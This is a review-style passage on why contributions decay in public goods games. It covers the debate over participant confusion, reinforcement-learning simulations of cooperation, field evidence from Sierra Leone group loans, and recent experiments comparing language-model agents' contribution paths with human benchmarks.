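Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion by training people better. Participants had to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback, before they could continue. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5% and 4% of participants in two experiments then misunderstood the game. Participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of contributor types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences mainly determine what people give to other people, and suggested that those who gave to computers were following social norms.

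Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that in the same data, 74% of participants in the second experiment gave the wrong answer to the comprehension question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. So at least 70% of them must have answered one question about the payoffs correctly and the other incorrectly.

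Wang and colleagues asked participants which contribution would earn them the most in a one-shot game if the rest of their group had given 30 tokens. The correct answer is zero. The older question was whether a player's most profitable contribution in a given round depends on what the others contribute, which it does not.

A participant can work out the first answer for a total of 30 tokens without realising that it would be the same for any other total. Strømland and colleagues suggest another reason people might get only the first question right. Some may believe their contribution can influence what the others give in the same round. Because the first question fixes the others' contributions in advance, this mistake doesn't affect their answer to it, but could make them answer yes to the second.

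However, the older question may exaggerate confusion. A player's earnings do depend on what others give, even though her best choice doesn't, so a hurried reader could easily answer about earnings instead. In Lausanne, 75% of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants, who hadn't received the extra training, failed to answer a similar question correctly. Wang and colleagues' training therefore seems to have made hardly any difference to this measure. The misunderstanding could be hard to correct, or the question could measure something other than what people need to know when they choose a contribution.

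Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers to the older question and participants' types. Strømland and colleagues reply that the sample of 72 people was too small to detect one. They cite a study by Fosgaard and colleagues, in which about 40% of 2,042 people answered a question similar to Wang's incorrectly despite first passing a quiz. Those who answered incorrectly differed in type from those who answered correctly.

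Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, also objected that Wang and colleagues had credited their training for the low level of confusion without a comparison group that received ordinary instructions. Fosgaard and Wengström prefer a test with six questions about what is best for the player and what is best for the group, since people can misunderstand either. With that test, measured confusion changed considerably when the instructions described the game as taking from the pot instead of giving to it.

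Wang and colleagues answered both letters, in *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024). In each, they maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is good advice for anyone who wants to measure social preferences, but it doesn't explain why contributions fell in earlier experiments, whose players had less training.

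People who misunderstand a game often don't know it, so asking them whether they understood can't replace testing them. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, but this doesn't show that the rest understood it.

### Telling players what pays

A more direct test of confusion is to tell people which choices maximise individual income and group income. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants this and left others to work it out. The information had no statistically significant effect on participants' contribution tables, on what they gave in a repeated game or on what they expected others to give. If most people gave because they didn't know that keeping the money pays more, the information should have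 reduced their contributions.

The result isn't conclusive, because people may read a statement about the best choice without fully accepting it. It also differs from the result of Saijo and Yamaguchi's experiment, in which players with a detailed payoff table gave less than players with a brief one, possibly because working through a table of earnings teaches people more than reading a sentence does.

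In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's data, 75 of the 153 participants who correctly answered that the best choice doesn't depend on the others still gave something to the computers in the final test. This is a puzzle for both sides, because neither fairness towards groupmates nor the misunderstanding that the question was designed to detect can explain it. Some of these participants may have been following a habit or a norm, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and others may have been confused in a way that the question missed.

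### Restarts outside the laboratory

People also make a fresh start in a setting they know well. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took loans in groups, typically of five, and repaid them monthly. If a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to further loans. If it repaid on time, it could take another loan under the same rules.

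The researchers measured the share of each monthly instalment that a group paid within 30 days. Among groups that took out another loan, this share fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month during a loan, then rose by 4.24 points when the next one began. After each restart, it fell faster than before.

Sabin and colleagues argue that people who have repaid several loans are no longer learning the rules, so learning can't explain why their repayments fall and then recover. They also doubt that the borrowers were planning for a last round, because the lender set no limit on the number of loans. In interviews, borrowers described one another as "relaxed" or "tired of paying". The researchers conclude that motivation and effort fade over time, and that a restart renews them.

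This game differs from the laboratory one because a borrower can gain by paying when that payment decides whether the group gets another loan. Borrowers also expected the restarts. Before each new loan, the lender's staff reminded the group of its duties, and the members then received new money, which makes repayment easier. To reduce the influence of money, the researchers also measured how promptly groups made any payment, however small, and found the same decline and recovery. The borrowers' behaviour doesn't show what causes decay in a linear public goods game, but it suggests that people can slacken and start afresh without being confused about what they stand to lose.

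## 1995 to the present: Contribution paths of simulated learners

A simulated learner has no motives beyond its programmed rule. If a group of such learners follows the same contribution path as people do, the rule is enough to produce that path, though a different process may produce it in people. Simulations can therefore show which patterns payoff-based learning alone could explain.

### Rewarding whatever paid

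The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed one of the standard rules in 1995. Their learner keeps a weight *q* for each possible contribution. If it gives *k* tokens in round *t* and earns *x*, it adds the earnings to that contribution's weight,

*qₖ*(*t* + 1) = *qₖ*(*t*) + *x*

and leaves the other weights alone. Its chance of giving *k* tokens next time is *qₖ* divided by the sum of all the weights. Fuller versions also let old weights fade and add a little to the weights of similar choices.

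Suppose a learner can give all 20 of its tokens or none, in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.4, and both choices start with a weight of 50. The other three give 30 tokens between them. If the learner keeps its tokens, it earns 32, and its chance of giving next time drops from 50% to 38%. If it gives them, it earns 20, and its chance of giving rises to 58%. On average, the chance of giving falls by 1.9 percentage points in this round. The rule makes any choice that earns something more likely, regardless of what another choice would have earned, so giving becomes rarer only because keeping earns more.

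The weights grow during the game, so each new result matters less. If both weights were 500, the same round would lower the chance of giving by only 0.3 percentage points on average. The rule therefore produces a path that falls fastest at the start and then flattens out well above zero, which looks roughly like decay. Masiliunas argues more generally that payoff-based learners should reach equilibrium in the long run, but may take far longer than an experiment lasts if they learn little from their earnings.

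The rule can't produce a drop in contributions at the end of a game or a restart effect, because the learner has no information about which round is last and its weights don't change when a new game starts.

### How other players hide the cost of giving

People also have difficulty learning from their own earnings because most of the variation in those earnings comes from other players. If a player in a game with an MPCR of 0.4 cuts her contribution by 10 tokens, she keeps 10 more and gets 4 less from the pot, so she gains 6. But if the others together give 15 tokens less in the same round, she loses 0.4 × 15 = 6, and her earnings don't change.

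A player who contributes one token less gains 1 − *m*, where *m* is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), but a fall of (1 − *m*)/*m* tokens in the others' total contribution offsets that gain. This is 1.5 tokens at an MPCR of 0.4 and a third of a token at 0.75. A higher return makes giving cheaper and its cost harder to notice, so contributions should decay more slowly.

Group size matters because more groupmates add more variation. If everyone's contributions vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between a player's contributions and her earnings is

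−(1 − *m*) / √[(1 − *m*)² + *m*²(*n* − 1)]

A correlation of −1 would mean that giving more always went with earning less, and 0 that her earnings taught her nothing. For the four combinations that Isaac and Walker compared, the formula gives:

| Group size | MPCR | Correlation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.80 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.3 | −0.61 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 57% |
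| 10 | 0.75 | −0.11 | 59% |

The harder the cost was to detect, the more people gave.

Burton-Chellew and West estimated such correlations by simulation. One player stepped through eleven contribution levels, from nothing to everything, while the groupmates gave random amounts. They repeated this 10,000 times for every combination of group size and return in their collection of published games. The simulated correlations were better than the influence measure at predicting how fast people's contributions fell. This slightly favours learning over the idea that people keep giving while they can hope to gain from cooperation, because the break-even measure behind that idea ranks games exactly as influence does. But one measure can also fit better than another merely because its mathematical form happens to suit the data.

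The correlation formula assumes that players vary their contributions independently. If all four players in a group with an MPCR of 0.4 cut their contributions by 10 tokens at the same time, each gains 6 tokens from her own cut and loses 12 from the others', so everyone ends up 6 tokens worse off and has reason to regret the cut. Learners change their contributions at different times or by different amounts, and without this variation they would not discover that free riding raises their own earnings.

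### How people search

Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, looked at what individual players did after their earnings rose or fell. Their 236 participants had 40 coins a round and played 20-round games in groups of four, regrouped at random each time. The MPCR was 0.4 in some games and 1.6 in others, where giving everything earned the most. These are the results from people who began with the black box, and so didn't know they were playing with anyone:

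| | After earnings held steady or rose | After earnings fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same amount again | 33% | 23% |
| Average size of a change | 9.2 coins | 11.4 coins |
| Went back to the previous amount after trying a new one | 8% | 21% |
| Average next change after a raise | −1.6 coins | −6.5 coins |
| Average next change after a cut | +2.5 coins | +5.5 coins |

People stuck with contributions that paid well and searched more widely when those stopped paying well. But they didn't simply keep moving in a profitable direction. Even after a profitable cut, the next change was on average a small increase. Individual contributions therefore zigzag, and a decline is visible only over many rounds or many people.

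Nax and colleagues found similar habits among people who knew the rules, and concluded that people use payoff-based learning even with full information. In the informed games, people retreated about 4 coins further from a raise that had lowered their earnings than from one that had not, so they seem to have learned from unprofitable raises. There is little sign that they learned from profitable cuts, which is the habit that matters most for decay. Whether a cut had been profitable made a difference of only half a coin, which was not statistically significant.

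Burton-Chellew, Nax and West tested three rules for predicting when a player's contribution would rise or fall. In PsyPost's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015), Burton-Chellew explains that players following the first rule persist with changes that raised their own earnings and reverse those that lowered them. This rule helped predict choices in all three versions of the game: the black box, the ordinary game and one that also displayed groupmates' earnings. The second rule, which judged success by how much the other players earned, did not help predict choices in any version. The third, conditional cooperation, helped only in the ordinary game.

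These tests show that people tend to change their contributions in the direction the first rule predicts, but not that the rule alone would reproduce a whole path of human contributions. Players who followed only that rule would not match human contributions at a restart.

### Learners that resemble conditional cooperators

*Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) shows that players can give more after others have given more without paying attention to what the others do. Its simulated players never see anyone else's choices. Each has a fixed earnings threshold, called its aspiration, and becomes more likely to repeat a choice that earned more than this and less likely to repeat one that earned less.

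In their public goods game, four players have one unit each and the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 0.4. With an aspiration of 0.9, a player who gives everything is satisfied only if the others give more than about 42% of their money on average. A player who gives nothing earns at least 1 and is always satisfied. Generous groupmates therefore encourage a contributor to keep giving and stingy ones discourage it, so the player looks like a conditional cooperator. Giving satisfies players less reliably than free riding does, which also pushes contributions down.

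The researchers show the resulting path for a related game, in which 100 players on a grid each play a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Cooperation fell from 50% for about 20 rounds and then stayed level. This matches human data only roughly, because the researchers chose the starting level themselves and made players carry out the wrong choice 20% of the time, which kept cooperation from dropping below 20%.

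Conditional cooperation in a repeated game is thus poor evidence about motives. But aspiration learning can't explain the contribution tables that Fischbacher and colleagues collected, because people filled them in for a one-shot game before they had earned anything. Ezaki and colleagues also simulated payoff-based learners who kept moving their contributions in whichever direction had last paid, as in the first of the three rules above. In a broad range of settings, these players did not look like conditional cooperators.

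### Learning combined with concern for others

The simulated learners described so far use only what they earned. People who have read the instructions can also work out what they would have earned by choosing differently. Individual evolutionary learning, a model by the economists Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard, gives simulated players this ability. Each player keeps a list of possible contributions and, after every round, calculates what each would have earned given what the others contributed. Better contributions replace worse ones on the list, and a few change at random. The player then draws its next contribution from the list, favouring those that would have earned more.

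Other players can't hide the cost of giving from such a learner. It compares contributions while holding the others' fixed, so giving 10 tokens less looks 6 tokens better in every round. If it cared only about money, it would soon stop giving. Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning, other-regarding preferences, and the voluntary contributions mechanism*, therefore added concern for others, which varies from player to player:

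satisfaction = own earnings + *β* × (group's average earnings) − *γ* × (amount by which own earnings fall short of that average)

The last term is zero for anyone who earns at least the average. Giving a token costs a player 1 − *m* and raises the group's average earnings by *m* − 1/*n*. While she gives less than the others, she earns more than they do and the last term doesn't apply, so she wants to give more only if

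*β* > (1 − *m*) / (*m* − 1/*n*)

A player with a lower *β* is a free rider. One with a higher *β* gives at least as much as the others do on average. If her *γ* is large, she is a conditional cooperator who only matches that average, because giving more would leave her earning less than the others. If her *γ* is small, she gives everything.

The threshold for *β* depends on the game. With an MPCR of 0.3, it is 14 in a group of four and 3.5 in a group of ten. With an MPCR of 0.75, it falls to 0.5 and 0.38 respectively. Somebody with a *β* of 2 would therefore free ride in both low-return games and contribute in both high-return ones. To test whether fairness explains the rate of decay, Burton-Chellew and West assumed a fixed mix of types, arguing that the idea of stable types would otherwise be almost meaningless. This model, however, lets a person's type change between games while her preferences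 stay the same, so their test doesn't rule it out.

The thresholds also rank Isaac and Walker's four games in the same order as the correlations. People give more in large groups and at high returns, which is equally consistent with a learner who can't detect the cost of giving and with one who detects it perfectly and cares about the group.

Arifovic and Ledyard report that their theory is the first to account for five regularities in the experiments at once, including the restart effect. If the lists start out random, contributions begin near half, then decay as the selfish players soon find that zero is best for them and the conditional cooperators follow the falling average. To produce the restart effect, the lists must also be reset, because a player who carried its list over into the new game would go on giving little. New random lists would immediately bring contributions back up to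 about half, but the model would then be assuming that people start afresh without explaining why.

Boosey (2013) extended the approach to players arranged in a circle, each of whom benefited only from their own contributions and their neighbours'. The extended model predicts free riding, conditional cooperation and unconditional giving, and many participants switched between these behaviours. This switching is hard to explain if each person has fixed preferences and the game stays the same.

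### Reaching cooperation by luck and losing it

Each member of a group earns more when all of them raise their contributions together, and less when all cut them. Learners who happen to cooperate at the same time could therefore learn to keep cooperating. Flache and Macy (2002) call this stochastic collusion, and found that both Roth and Erev's learning rule and an older one by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller predict it.

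Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, rebuilt Macy and Flache's simulations of the older rule. Two learners play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection 1. A lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Both learners have an aspiration of 2. If *p* is the probability of the choice a learner has just made, the rule changes it by

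*l* × *s* × (1 − *p*) if the result was satisfactory

*l* × *s* × *p* if it was not

Here *l* is the learning rate, and *s* is the distance between the payoff and the aspiration, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

The learners usually drift towards cooperating about 37% of the time, where the upward and downward pushes on their cooperation balance. But suppose two learners start at 50%, with a learning rate of 0.5, and cooperate together five times in a row. Each success makes the next more likely, and after the fifth, each cooperates with a probability of 88%. The chance of such a run at the outset is only about 2%, but in a long game it will happen eventually. If one of them then defects, both probabilities drop to 44% in a single round, because the defector was rewarded for defecting and the other was punished for cooperating. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that once both have reached 90%,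 there is a 44% chance that neither will ever defect again.

How long simulated learners take to reach cooperation depends heavily on their learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs were cooperating almost all the time after 512 rounds. At a rate of 1/16, learners were still cooperating only about 37% of the time after two million rounds. Cooperation should be even harder to reach in larger groups, since everyone has to cooperate at once. When each learner cooperates 37% of the time, two do so together in about 13% of rounds and four in about 2%.

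Cooperation reached this way is also fragile. When Izquierdo and colleagues made the learners carry out the wrong choice once in a thousand rounds, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. This simple mechanism produces rises and falls without anyone leaving the game, but their timing is irregular because each collapse follows a mistake and each recovery depends on a lucky run. The average over many pairs would therefore eventually be flat.

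People's contributions probably don't recover like this. Learners whose aspirations exceed the payoff from mutual defection keep trying other choices, so they can reach cooperation by chance. But Ezaki and colleagues, whose prisoner's dilemma also paid 1 point for mutual defection, got humanlike behaviour only when aspirations were below 1, which means the learners were satisfied when everybody defected.

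### Noise that helps cooperation

Learners with some memory can recover from a mistake without luck. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied pairs of learners that remember what both did in the previous round. For each of the four possible outcomes of that round, a learner estimates how much cooperating and defecting will earn it in the long run. It normally chooses the better option and occasionally tries one at random. This method, called temporal-difference learning, is common in machine learning.

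Pairs of these learners can settle into any of three stable patterns, but only one, "win-stay, lose-shift", reliably sustains cooperation. In this pattern, both learners cooperate if they made the same choice in the previous round and defect if they made different choices. If one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

To find out how often learners reach this pattern, Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from learning by basing each update on exact averages. At best, 40% to 50% of random starting points led to cooperation. When the learners relied on limited samples of experience, over 80% of pairs ended up cooperating. The researchers suggest that errors in the estimates move pairs out of the less stable patterns until they reach the cooperative one. In contrast, they mention other studies in which noise kept learners cycling between cooperation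 and defection.

Cooperation rose in these simulations, whereas people's contributions fall, but the rise took about 100,000 rounds in the faster version and about a million in the slower one. Neither would have changed noticeably within a ten-round experiment. The learners also valued the future highly and had no last round to anticipate, so the simulations provide no evidence about end drops.

### Training is not play

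For simulated learners, "cooperation declined" can mean either that a learner gave less as training went on or that a trained learner gave less from one round of a game to the next. Only the second resembles a contribution path in a ten-round experiment, though people who are learning as they play do a little of both.

The difference is clearest in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of values and learners can act in simple video-game worlds. In a 2017 study, Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind had learners gather apples that grew back faster when more apples were left nearby. Early in training, the learners gathered too poorly to deplete the apples much. As they improved, they depleted the apples and everyone's harvest collapsed. Later they learned to use a beam that temporarily removed rivals from the game, and the apples lasted longer again.

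The harvest rose, fell and recovered during training. Each point on the training curve summarizes an entire game, and the harvest within a game could follow a quite different path. At the greedy stage, for example, learners gathered a lot at the beginning of a game and then had little left to gather. Comparing such learners with people would require stopping the training and tracking the learners' choices from round to round.

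## 2025 to 2026: What contribution paths groups of language models produce

Researchers have also had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play public goods games. Each player, or agent, is a copy of a model that is given a written account of the rules and earlier rounds and replies with a contribution. The simulated learners changed as they played, but a language model's training ends before the game begins, so its contribution path reflects play, as a person's does, rather than training. If an agent gives less in round 10 than in round 1, the cause is either a difference in the text it received or chance, since a model's output is usually partly random.

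### Four patterns in one game

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds, choosing a group each round. As in the original experiment, players had 20 tokens to contribute and another 20 for rewards and punishment, and the pot grew by 60%.

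Each agent saw its own last five rounds, including its stated reasons, and anonymous records of what everyone had chosen and earned. The prompts set no goal and didn't include the number of rounds.

Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of these, OpenAI's o3-mini, can do so with low, medium or high effort. The researchers sorted the contribution paths into four patterns:

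| Model | Pattern | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Rising | 18.7 | 99.6% | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rising | 14.9 | 58.9% | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rising | 14.3 | 98.5% | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Rising | 13.7 | 97.5% | 53% | 0% |
| o1-mini | Collapsing | 5.4 | 28.0% | 24% | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Fixed | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0% | 7% |
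| o3-mini, medium effort | Fixed | 11.1 | 100% | 11% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Unstable | 12.6 | 70.5% | 66% | 30% |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 47.6% | 44% | 51% |

Every reasoning model gave less on average than any conventional model, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. But o3-mini gave more when it reasoned with more effort. Higher contributions also didn't always make a group richer. GPT-4o-mini gave 5.6 tokens more than o1-preview but earned about two tokens less per round, because punishment destroyed much of the gain from its contributions.

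The rising paths resemble what people did in the original experiment, where nearly everyone ended up in the group with sanctions and contributed almost everything. But people used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while all four conventional models used at least twice as many rewards as punishments.

The researchers repeated the game with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini under different returns, punishment costs and endowments, running each version once. Llama always gave between 86% and 95% of its tokens. o1-mini's average contribution ranged from 7% to 50%, and was lowest when the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5. People usually give more when the return is higher, so neither model responded to the return as people do.

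### The evidence for oscillation

The claim that some models oscillate rests on two runs. Reasoning models were expensive, so the researchers ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each, compared with five times for the others. The seven agents in a run share a history, so they aren't seven independent cases.

A cycle is also hard to identify in fifteen rounds, because average contributions that varied at random would change direction about nine times in a game of that length. The researchers classified the paths by their shape and, unlike Semmann and colleagues, didn't test for a regular order.

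The totals suggest that contributions swung because agents kept changing groups. Each run contained 105 decisions. With o3-mini at high effort, agents chose the group without sanctions 31 times and gave five tokens or fewer 31 times. With o1-preview, the two counts were 55 and 54. If these were largely the same decisions, agents gave little in the group without sanctions and generously in the other. An agent could do this while following the same rule throughout. There might be no swings in an ordinary public goods game, which has only one group.

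Both models are also old now. All the models in the study date from 2024 except o3-mini, whose version is from 31 January 2025.

### Language models against a human benchmark

Language models' contributions might still decay in an ordinary game, even if they rise in one with sanctions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used the ordinary game, with groups of four, an endowment of 20 points a round, ten rounds and an MPCR of 0.4. Fischbacher and Gächter had used the same group size, endowment and MPCR with people. The twelve models were all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and nearly all played 30 games.

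Bin Tareaf set the human benchmark at 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the last. A model matched it if its average was reliably within ten percentage points. These are the results for the eleven models with enough runs (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters):

| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
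| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Phi-3-mini | 53% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 99% |

Eight models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but no model did in the last. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed level in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B. That model started at the level where people are expected to end and then stopped contributing, so it does not closely match the human pattern either.

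The benchmark for the last round is lower than the average of about 27% that the figures from Burton-Chellew and West imply for round 10. But no model would have matched that average either, so the choice of benchmark doesn't affect the result.

Models and people behave less alike in round 1 than their similar averages suggest. The first-round average for Qwen3-14B was 50% in every game, with no measurable variation, so its agents were probably all giving exactly half, whereas people reach a similar average with very different individual contributions. The models' training data may also have included accounts of these experiments, but a model that simply reproduced the published results should have reproduced the decline as well.

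For comparison, Bin Tareaf put two simple programs into the same game. Contributions by a simulated conditional cooperator, based on the types Fischbacher and colleagues found, fell from 48% to 7%. Those by a learner following Roth and Erev's rule fell by only three percentage points, though they might have fallen faster with other starting weights. The conditional cooperator's decline shows that this version of the game does not prevent decay.

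When Bin Tareaf presented the same information differently in the prompts, for example by writing the history as prose or changing the agents' names, contributions still fell only in Qwen3-32B. Changing the content, for example by giving agents a self-interested personality or describing the choices in moral terms, occasionally produced a decline in three other models.

The option to punish one another reduced last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percentage points, whereas Fehr and Gächter found that it raised contributions among people. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. Punishment may have discouraged the agents from giving, or they may have punished more because contributions were falling.

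### Experiments in which contributions fell

Other researchers have found that language models' contributions decay in a way much closer to humans'. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large in groups of three, with instructions in English or Vietnamese. In each of ten rounds, an agent either paid 10 units into the pot or kept them. The multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, giving an MPCR of 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97.

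On average, 40% to 60% of agents contributed at first, and contributions then declined in both languages. Agents gave more at higher multipliers, as people do. With Vietnamese instructions, contributions often dropped more steeply in the early rounds and ended lower. Among agents told to be cooperative, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. It was largest for GPT-4o and almost absent for Mistral Large.

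*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in groups of ten. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 over ten rounds with an MPCR of 0.3. Contributions typically began at about 55% and fell by an estimated 3.1 percentage points a round. In people, contributions fall by an average of 2.4 points a round, from a start of 49%.

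But the estimate of 3.1 points applies to DeepSeek-V3 when agents saw only the group's average contribution. Contributions fell even faster with GPT-4.1. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, adding up the study's estimates gives a slight rise. The estimates also imply no decline for DeepSeek-V3 when agents saw what each of the others had given. The researchers ran only three games per condition, with the models' randomness turned off.

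These agents' contributions also did not fall in absolute terms, because Hu and colleagues made each agent's wealth at the end of one round its endowment for the next. If all ten agents gave 55% of their wealth at first and 3.1 percentage points less each round, they would each contribute 5.5 tokens in round 1 and about 670 in round 10. An agent that gives a smaller percentage of its wealth as that wealth multiplies may not be doing the same thing as a person who gives fewer tokens out of a constant 20.

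### Why the results disagree

In the public goods game of *When Agents Lie* (2026), average earnings over ten rounds rose from 5.00 to 6.07 for Claude, fell from 5.99 to 5.21 for Llama and ended about where they began for GPT. Groups earn more when they contribute more, so contributions probably rose for Claude, fell for Llama and stayed fairly level for GPT. This gives some support to the idea that some models are inclined to cooperate and others to free ride.

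But the same model can follow different paths in different games. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's contributions both rose in the game with sanctions, but GPT-4o's fell in the three-player game and DeepSeek-V3's fell in Hu's game. People's contributions also rise with sanctions and fall without them, so these two models may resemble people more than Bin Tareaf's smaller models do. If sanctions made the difference, the agents seem to have responded to rewards or to the possibility of punishment, since they hardly punished anyone.

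The three-player game differed from Bin Tareaf's in several ways that could explain its decline. Its prompt told every agent, "Your goal is to maximize your personal payoff", and showed what an agent would lose by being the only one to contribute. An agent that follows this prompt should contribute nothing, and it may stop contributing after seeing others keep their money for only a few rounds.

Huynh and colleagues also gave their agents selfish or cooperative personalities. The selfish agents contributed at most about 2% of the time. If many agents give almost nothing and many others usually give, the average can start near half even though no agent contributes about half the time. In mixed groups, the selfish agents could also have led the cooperative ones to contribute less, as free riders do with conditional cooperators. Bin Tareaf's study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma provides some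 evidence that personalities matter this much, since a self-interested personality removed all cooperation from two models that otherwise always cooperated.

Limiting agents to giving everything or nothing may also affect the path of contributions. Several of the level paths stay at exactly half. Qwen3-14B gave 10 points out of 20 throughout, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the same pattern in o3-mini. Agents in the three-player game couldn't give half. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hu's agents could give any percentage and their contributions still fell.

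No experiment has changed these features one at a time with the same models, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The three-player game also used larger, commercial models, which may respond more to instructions and incentives than the small ones Bin Tareaf tested.

### Does a level path mean that agents don't adapt?

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that the type of game determines how language models play, and that they keep playing that way throughout. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in 360 combinations of settings, using the same game as Bin Tareaf, and compared them with 96 people in St. Gallen. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the average contribution for each model size rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, and in none as steeply as among the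 people.

Teo also asked the models how much they would give at different average contributions by others, much as Fischbacher and colleagues had asked people. The largest model gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each additional token from the others, which is roughly what human conditional cooperators do. Teo concludes that the model can respond to others but doesn't update its response as the game goes on.

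Steady contributions don't show that agents fail to adapt, because a conditional cooperator's contributions need not decline. Suppose that four agents each give 5 tokens plus half of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they start at 10 tokens, they will give 10 in every round, even though each is responding to the others. If they instead give 1 token plus half of that average, they will drop to 6 in the second round and approach 2. Both groups respond equally strongly to a change in others' contributions. To find out whether agents adapt, researchers have to change the contributions the agents see.

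Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, did this with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the family that Teo studied. Agents normally saw only their own history and a summary of the group's last result, but the researchers let some of them also see what particular others had done. Over 20 rounds, agents tended to move their contributions toward those of the agents they could see, beyond any general trend in the group. Groups did best when no agent could see another's contributions. The students in Neugebauer and colleagues' study also kept giving when they saw no results, although Ilami and Heydari's agents still had the group summary.

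Hu and colleagues changed the other players instead by adding programs that always contributed everything. With one such program in a group of ten, contributions from the other nine agents barely declined, and with two they rose slightly. So language models can respond to what others do, and the fixed play that Teo describes is more a feature of the average path than of the agents.

### Newer models

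Most of the models discussed so far were one or two years old by late 2026. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. Their game has a threshold, so giving can sometimes leave a player better off. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everything they have kept. The group does best by giving nothing when the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, and by giving exactly 120 when it is higher.

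All the models except Grok 4.20 gave close to the equal share of 20 units at every risk above zero. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 99.7% of agents gave exactly 2 units in every round. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%.

Every model but GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, although this cost the agents money and protected nothing. Neutral wording made little difference. But when the researchers added that only an agent's own cash payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This strengthens the suspicion that the instruction to maximise one's own payoff helped to bring contributions down in the three-player game. (Grok 4.20 ignored the instruction and went on giving nearly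 everything.)

The paper's title is a little too strong, since it describes the models' response to risk better than their response to other players. Huynh and colleagues also placed single agents among programs that always gave 0, 2 or 4 units. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what the agent gave, while risk explained hardly any. But the agents seldom chose the most profitable response, and Qwen3-235B gave more to partners who gave nothing.

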